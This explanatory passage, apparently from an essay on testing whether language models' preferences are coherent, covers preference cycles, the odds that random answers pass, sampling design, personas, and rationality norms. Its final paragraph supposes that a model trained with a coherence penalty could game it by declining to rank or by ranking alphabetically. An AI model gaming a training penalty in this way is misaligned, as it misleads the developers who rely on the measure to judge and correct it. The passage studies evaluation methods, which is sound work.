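The model ranked six of the ten pairs, and its judgements contain two forbidden cycles. In the first, it ranked the bridge above lessons for 110, lessons for 110 above lessons for 100, lessons for 100 above the well, and the well above the bridge. In the second, it ranked the clinic above the well and the well above the bridge, but rated the clinic and the bridge as equally good. A search for cycles of three strict preferences would have missed both, because the first has four strict preferences and the second includes a tie.

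Both cycles include the preference for the well over the bridge, so withdrawing that one judgement removes them both. The smallest number of withdrawals needed measures how far the list is from being extendible, but it doesn't show which judgements are mistaken. All 20 answers supported the preference for the well, so a foundation might prefer to ask again about two of the other judgements.

The five remaining judgements rank the clinic and the bridge equal first, followed by lessons for 110, lessons for 100 and the well. They imply that the clinic ranks above lessons for 110, although the model answered 19 times that it couldn't rank the two. This violates transitivity but is compatible with extendibility. A tester who thinks rational preferences must be transitive could report such cases separately.

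The test then adds lotteries that give the clinic with some probability and the well otherwise. The model prefers lessons for 100 to a 60% chance of the clinic, and it prefers a 50% chance of the clinic to lessons for 110. If the clinic has utility 1 and the well has utility 0, lessons for 100 must be worth more than 0.6 and lessons for 110 less than 0.5. But the model prefers lessons for 110 to lessons for 100, so the linear programme has no solution. For a solution to exist, the model now has to withdraw at least two of its eight judgements.

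### Could random answers pass?

Passing the test means little if random answers would often pass too. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces this way of assessing a test to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers who choose at random. In 1987 Stephen Bronars examined how often these consumers would fail such tests.

Suppose a system gives a random strict answer to every pair of n outcomes. There are 2^(n(n−1)/2) equally likely sets of answers, and n! of these contain no cycles.

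| Outcomes | Pairs | Chance that random answers contain no cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 11.7% |
| 8 | 28 | 0.015% |

Gaps make the test easier to pass, and a system that ranks nothing always passes. If the foundation's model had given random strict answers to the six pairs it ranked, and declined the other four, it would have avoided cycles 66% of the time. The protocol therefore reports the share of pairs ranked, and a tester should also simulate random answers on exactly those pairs.

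Allowing a few errors also makes the test easier to pass. With five outcomes and all ten pairs ranked, random strict answers require at most one withdrawal 59% of the time. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), a study of whether people consider their choices separately or together, random choices pass one of the tests 9.1% of the time when no errors are allowed and 40.5% when two are allowed.

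The choice of pairs matters as much as their number. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a tester asks about each pair with probability p, all three pairs in a given triple come up with probability p³. If a tester draws 435 pairs at random from the 124,750 that 500 outcomes form, fewer than one triple on average will have all its pairs included, and even a system that answers at random will produce a three-way cycle in only about one test in five. If the tester instead asks about all 435 pairs among 30 outcomes, the test will include 4,060 complete triples, and random answers will make about 1,015 of them cyclic.

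The second design covers only 30 outcomes. A tester can cover more by running it on several different sets, but would miss any conflicts between the sets.

A single run can also mislead. Pokharel and colleagues describe a system that draws a random ranking at the start of each run and keeps to it. It never produces a cycle within a run, but its rankings are unrelated from one run to the next. The researchers compared three models on prioritising homeless households and emergency patients. Llama had the fewest cycles within a run, while Qwen's rankings agreed most across runs. If each repetition came from a new run, the protocol would detect the random ranker, because its answers to the same pair would rarely agree 18 times in 20.

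### Whose answers are they?

The test assumes that all the answers come from a single agent. Some researchers think of a language model as a collection of possible characters, and different prompts may bring out different ones. Pooling the characters' answers could produce cycles, as combining the three voters' rankings did. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that a forecaster and a shopper should agree. Chawla and colleagues mixed prompts that assigned a role, such as a professional comedian, with prompts that didn't. That mix could explain some of the disagreement they found, but not the violations within a single prompt.

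Fixing the role also limits the result to that role. Buchanan and Foster similarly note that the attitudes to risk they measured in their portfolios need not describe a model's behaviour elsewhere.

A model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict what it does in a task. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave language models 24 descriptions of what to value. They measured the resulting preferences with 15 standard instruments and had the language models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. Preferences estimated from the instruments did not consistently predict play. Models of behaviour fitted to one game predicted play in the others to some extent.

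One method estimates preferences together with habits such as planning only one step ahead or repeating the last move. This matters for any test of extendibility, because a system with coherent preferences can still make conflicting choices if it plans poorly. A test meant to predict how an agent will behave at work should include choices from that work, not only a questionnaire.

### Do the norms apply, and would a pass be reassuring?

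Philosophers also dispute whether a language model ought to be coherent. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish an irrational system, which breaks norms that apply to it, from an arational one, such as a toaster, to which no such norms apply. They argue that a model trained only to predict text is arational, because its internal states need only help predict the text, which is full of contradictions. Training for truthfulness gives those states the further function of representing the world accurately. Inconsistent beliefs fail at this because the world contains no contradictions.

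Hofweber and colleagues apply this argument only to beliefs and leave desires for later. It might extend to preferences on the judgement reading, where a preference is a judgement about which outcome is better, if such judgements can be true. It is less convincing for a model trained to please its users, since different users want different things. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a model that contradicts itself may be reasoning badly or reproducing its training text well. Hofweber and colleagues think only experiments with controlled training text could distinguish the two.

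A person deciding whether to use a system doesn't have to settle whether it is irrational or merely arational. If an automated buyer acts on a cycle of preferences, its owner loses money either way.

Passing the test doesn't show that a model has good aims either. If we reverse every judgement on an extendible list, the new list is also extendible, because whenever a utility function u fits the first list, −u fits the second. A model that preferred people to suffer could therefore score exactly as well as one that preferred them to flourish. Andrews stresses that a coherent model's probabilities and utilities could both be terrible, and he intends his measures to supplement other checks.

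He also suggests using them as penalties in training, which would require some care. Penalizing only conflicts would reward a model for answering "cannot rank" more often. If the format forced the model to choose, it could still avoid the penalty by ranking everything alphabetically.
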